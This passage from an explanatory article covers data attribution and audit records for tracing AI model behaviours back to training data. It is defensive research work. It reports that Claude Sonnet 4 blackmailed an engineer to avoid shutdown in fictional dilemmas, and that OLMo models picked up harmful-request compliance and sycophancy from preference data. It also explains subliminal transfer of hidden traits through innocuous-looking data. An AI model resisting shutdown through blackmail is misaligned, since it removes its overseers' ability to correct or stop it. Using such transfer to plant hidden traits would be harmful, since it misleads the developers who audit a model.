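The control beat every targeted method in two of the three runs. Without it, TracIn would have looked successful, at more than four times the chance rate. The control did well because this type of reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt with each other, so the model learns nothing from them if they all get the same reward. A bonus for one response creates a difference, so large gradients marked the steps in which the model was learning something. Among the early steps with any learning, every method came within about three percentage points of chance. The software had stored only one gradient per step, so no method could have told apart two responses from the same step.

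Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response. The training log stored only fingerprints of the responses, not their text, so this test used new responses from a saved checkpoint. By that point in training, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so responses without it were unusual. As a result, a simple measure of each response's probability under the model identified QZXBT at least as well as the gradient methods did.

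The next table adjusts for this. Its second to fourth rows give each method's AUROC for picking out responses with QZXBT, where 0.5 is chance. The last two rows give the cosine similarity between the gradient for the QZXBT token alone and the method's target gradient.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts answered with QZXBT | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
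| Direction, with a fresh set of responses | 0.45 | 0.53 | – |
| Size of the gradient only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| QZXBT token, target from real responses | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| QZXBT token, target from an artificial reply | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

The three runs had identical settings apart from their random seeds. Direction failed in the first run and worked in the second, while size did the opposite. When the saved model from the second run wrote new responses, the result for direction was no longer distinguishable from chance. A researcher who had done only the second run, with only the first set of responses, would have reported that direction worked.

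Only the QZXBT token itself gave a signal that held in all three runs, and only when the target came from places where the model had really used it. In a whole response, the other tokens obscure this signal. The result is promising, but a plain text search would also have found QZXBT, and nobody has shown that the signal works for behaviour that isn't marked by a distinctive word. Nautiyal also tested only one small model and one training algorithm.

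### Mislabelled examples

Attribution has worked better on a fault that arose by accident. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The model normally refuses harmful requests, but it complied about 8% of the time when the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit.

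The fault appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected responses to favour the accepted kind. OLMo 2's developers used 378,341 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri computed a direction for the fault by subtracting the activations for harmless replies from those for harmful ones. They also computed the difference in activations between the two responses in every pair, ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the fault's direction, removed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained. The original model complied 7.6% of the time, and the table shows how often the retrained models did.

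| Pairs removed | Chosen at random | Gradient method | AI judge of toxicity | Activation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

Random removal gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of a point or so may be noise. The fall from 7.6% to 2.9%, a reduction of 63%, is much too large to be noise. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the same 30,000 pairs lowered the rate to 1.7%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 72.5% to about 68%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the AI judge.

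In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. A person could see the problem by reading the pair, which is probably why a fairly simple AI judge did almost as well.

The most effective repair used the record of which model had written each response. Some of the twenty models appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all data from the worst four, the rate fell to as little as 1.2%, an 85% reduction.

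### A cause spread over the whole dataset

The same activation method failed on OLMo 3, a later model in the family. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not lower it.

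None of the pairs directly taught the model to give in to false objections. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, none of which showed this behavior. Accepted responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%).

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the pairs. For about half of them, Qwen3-32B had written the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gives in 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on pairs from different authors and found that one number predicted most of the variation:

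ln(rate of the accepted responses' author / rate of the rejected responses' author)

For the two Qwen models this is ln 22.5, or about 3.1. Reversing the labels changes it to −3.1, and it would be zero for two authors who give in equally often.

A removal test can mislead when the cause is spread this widely through the data. Blank and colleagues estimate that a developer could discard over 70% of the data without reducing the behaviour, so testing each part alone makes it seem unrelated to the behaviour. They found the cause by changing which models wrote the responses while keeping the prompts the same. They couldn't calculate the same ratio for Tülu 3, another public dataset, because its developers had not specified which model wrote each response.

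### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass from one model to another through text that contains only numbers. Cloud et al. discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489". Software discards any output that contains something other than three-digit numbers. A "student" model then trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. After training, the student is more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

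Part of the explanation is that a teacher that loves cats would occasionally choose different numbers from one that loves owls. The positions where their choices differ are rare, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi et al. in which leaving them out of the training removed most of the effect. The student learns to make the same choices as its teacher, and if both started from the same weights, the easiest way to do so apparently also gives the student the teacher's preference.

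Skills can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and training on those answers made a student with the same base model better at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison model, although it could learn the task directly.

The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes strengthened the student's preference for a similar colour more than for the same one. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's known traits could miss this.

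Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and it disappeared in their tests when they trained all the weights. It also depends on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty. The original model's rate was 9%. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it also makes the trait easy to miss. A test with the wrong prompt would show almost no sign of the preference, which could reappear in use.

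Reading the numbers in the training data would not help trace the tendency. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, expect standard data audits to miss the signal. However, they found that the data's gradients correlate with the direction that gave the teacher model its trait, so gradients may eventually be useful for audits.

Suppose 400 of the shop's 2,000 training examples are lists of response times that another model invented. A record that describes them as "numbers, checked for format" is accurate but doesn't help trace a tendency back to its source. The record has to name the model, its base model and the instructions it had when it wrote the lists. Using a different base model doesn't fully prevent a tendency from spreading, because OLMo 3 picked up a habit of giving in from the Qwen models through preference pairs.

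### Training as an approved revision

Developers also train models to have particular tendencies on purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a dated, published document, describes Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It resembles an approved revision in the shop's record. But approving a text, or a dataset based on it, doesn't establish that the trained model has the intended tendency.

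Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report experiments on this gap from May. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers trained it further on different material:

| Training material | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
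|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that also gave good reasons for it. The advice data was the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who saw only the scores would have thought the problem was solved.

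In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character.

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the source of the original misbehaviour. They think the main problem was that almost all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in stories. In support, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The success of the new stories fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the stories could have worked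 even if the cause was different. If they are right, removing safety examples one by one would never have found the problem, because the relevant examples were missing.

These results are for methods that the researchers selected because they generalised well. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training as a whole often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, and together they are a good reason to record the intended tendency and the measured one separately.

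Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described, so a reader could not trace the difference from a record of the alignment training alone.

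### What a training record should contain

The table lists what a developer would need in order to trace a tendency later.

| Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Full text of every example, with a fingerprint | Nobody can compute a gradient from a fingerprint alone |
| Author of every example: a person, a model (with its version, base model, instructions and earlier fine-tuning) or "unknown" | A trait can pass through text that doesn't mention it |
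| For preference pairs, the author of each response, who chose between them and by what rule | The contrast between two authors can matter more than anything in the text |
| Filters and rewrites, with their instructions | In the advice data, leaving out the final rewrite raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19% |
| Order of the training stages, with a checkpoint before and after each | Retraining needs a starting point, and earlier stages affect later ones |
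| Training method, settings, prompts and random seeds | The same data can have different effects |
| For reinforcement learning, every response, its reward and the version of the scoring software | A bonus may have rewarded something nobody intended |
| Intended behaviour, with the document's version and the approver | The developer can compare the intention with the result |
| Behaviour tests before and after each stage, including some unlike the training data | They narrow the search to one stage |
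| Attribution results, with the controls and the number of runs | They are inferred labels until retraining confirms them |

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to trace a tendency back to training. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model with published post-training data and checkpoints. An organisation that rents its model could still ask the provider for the results of behaviour tests run before and after each training stage, which reveal much less about the data.

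The shop can do better with its own fine-tuned model. If the record shows that one outside model wrote the 400 lists of response times, the maintainers can test them as a group. They would train five models on all the data, five without the lists, and five without 400 other examples chosen at random. At an hour each, that takes 15 hours instead of 83 days. If the agent's preference for long limits disappears only when the lists are missing, the maintainers have found the source, even if no single list would have looked suspicious.
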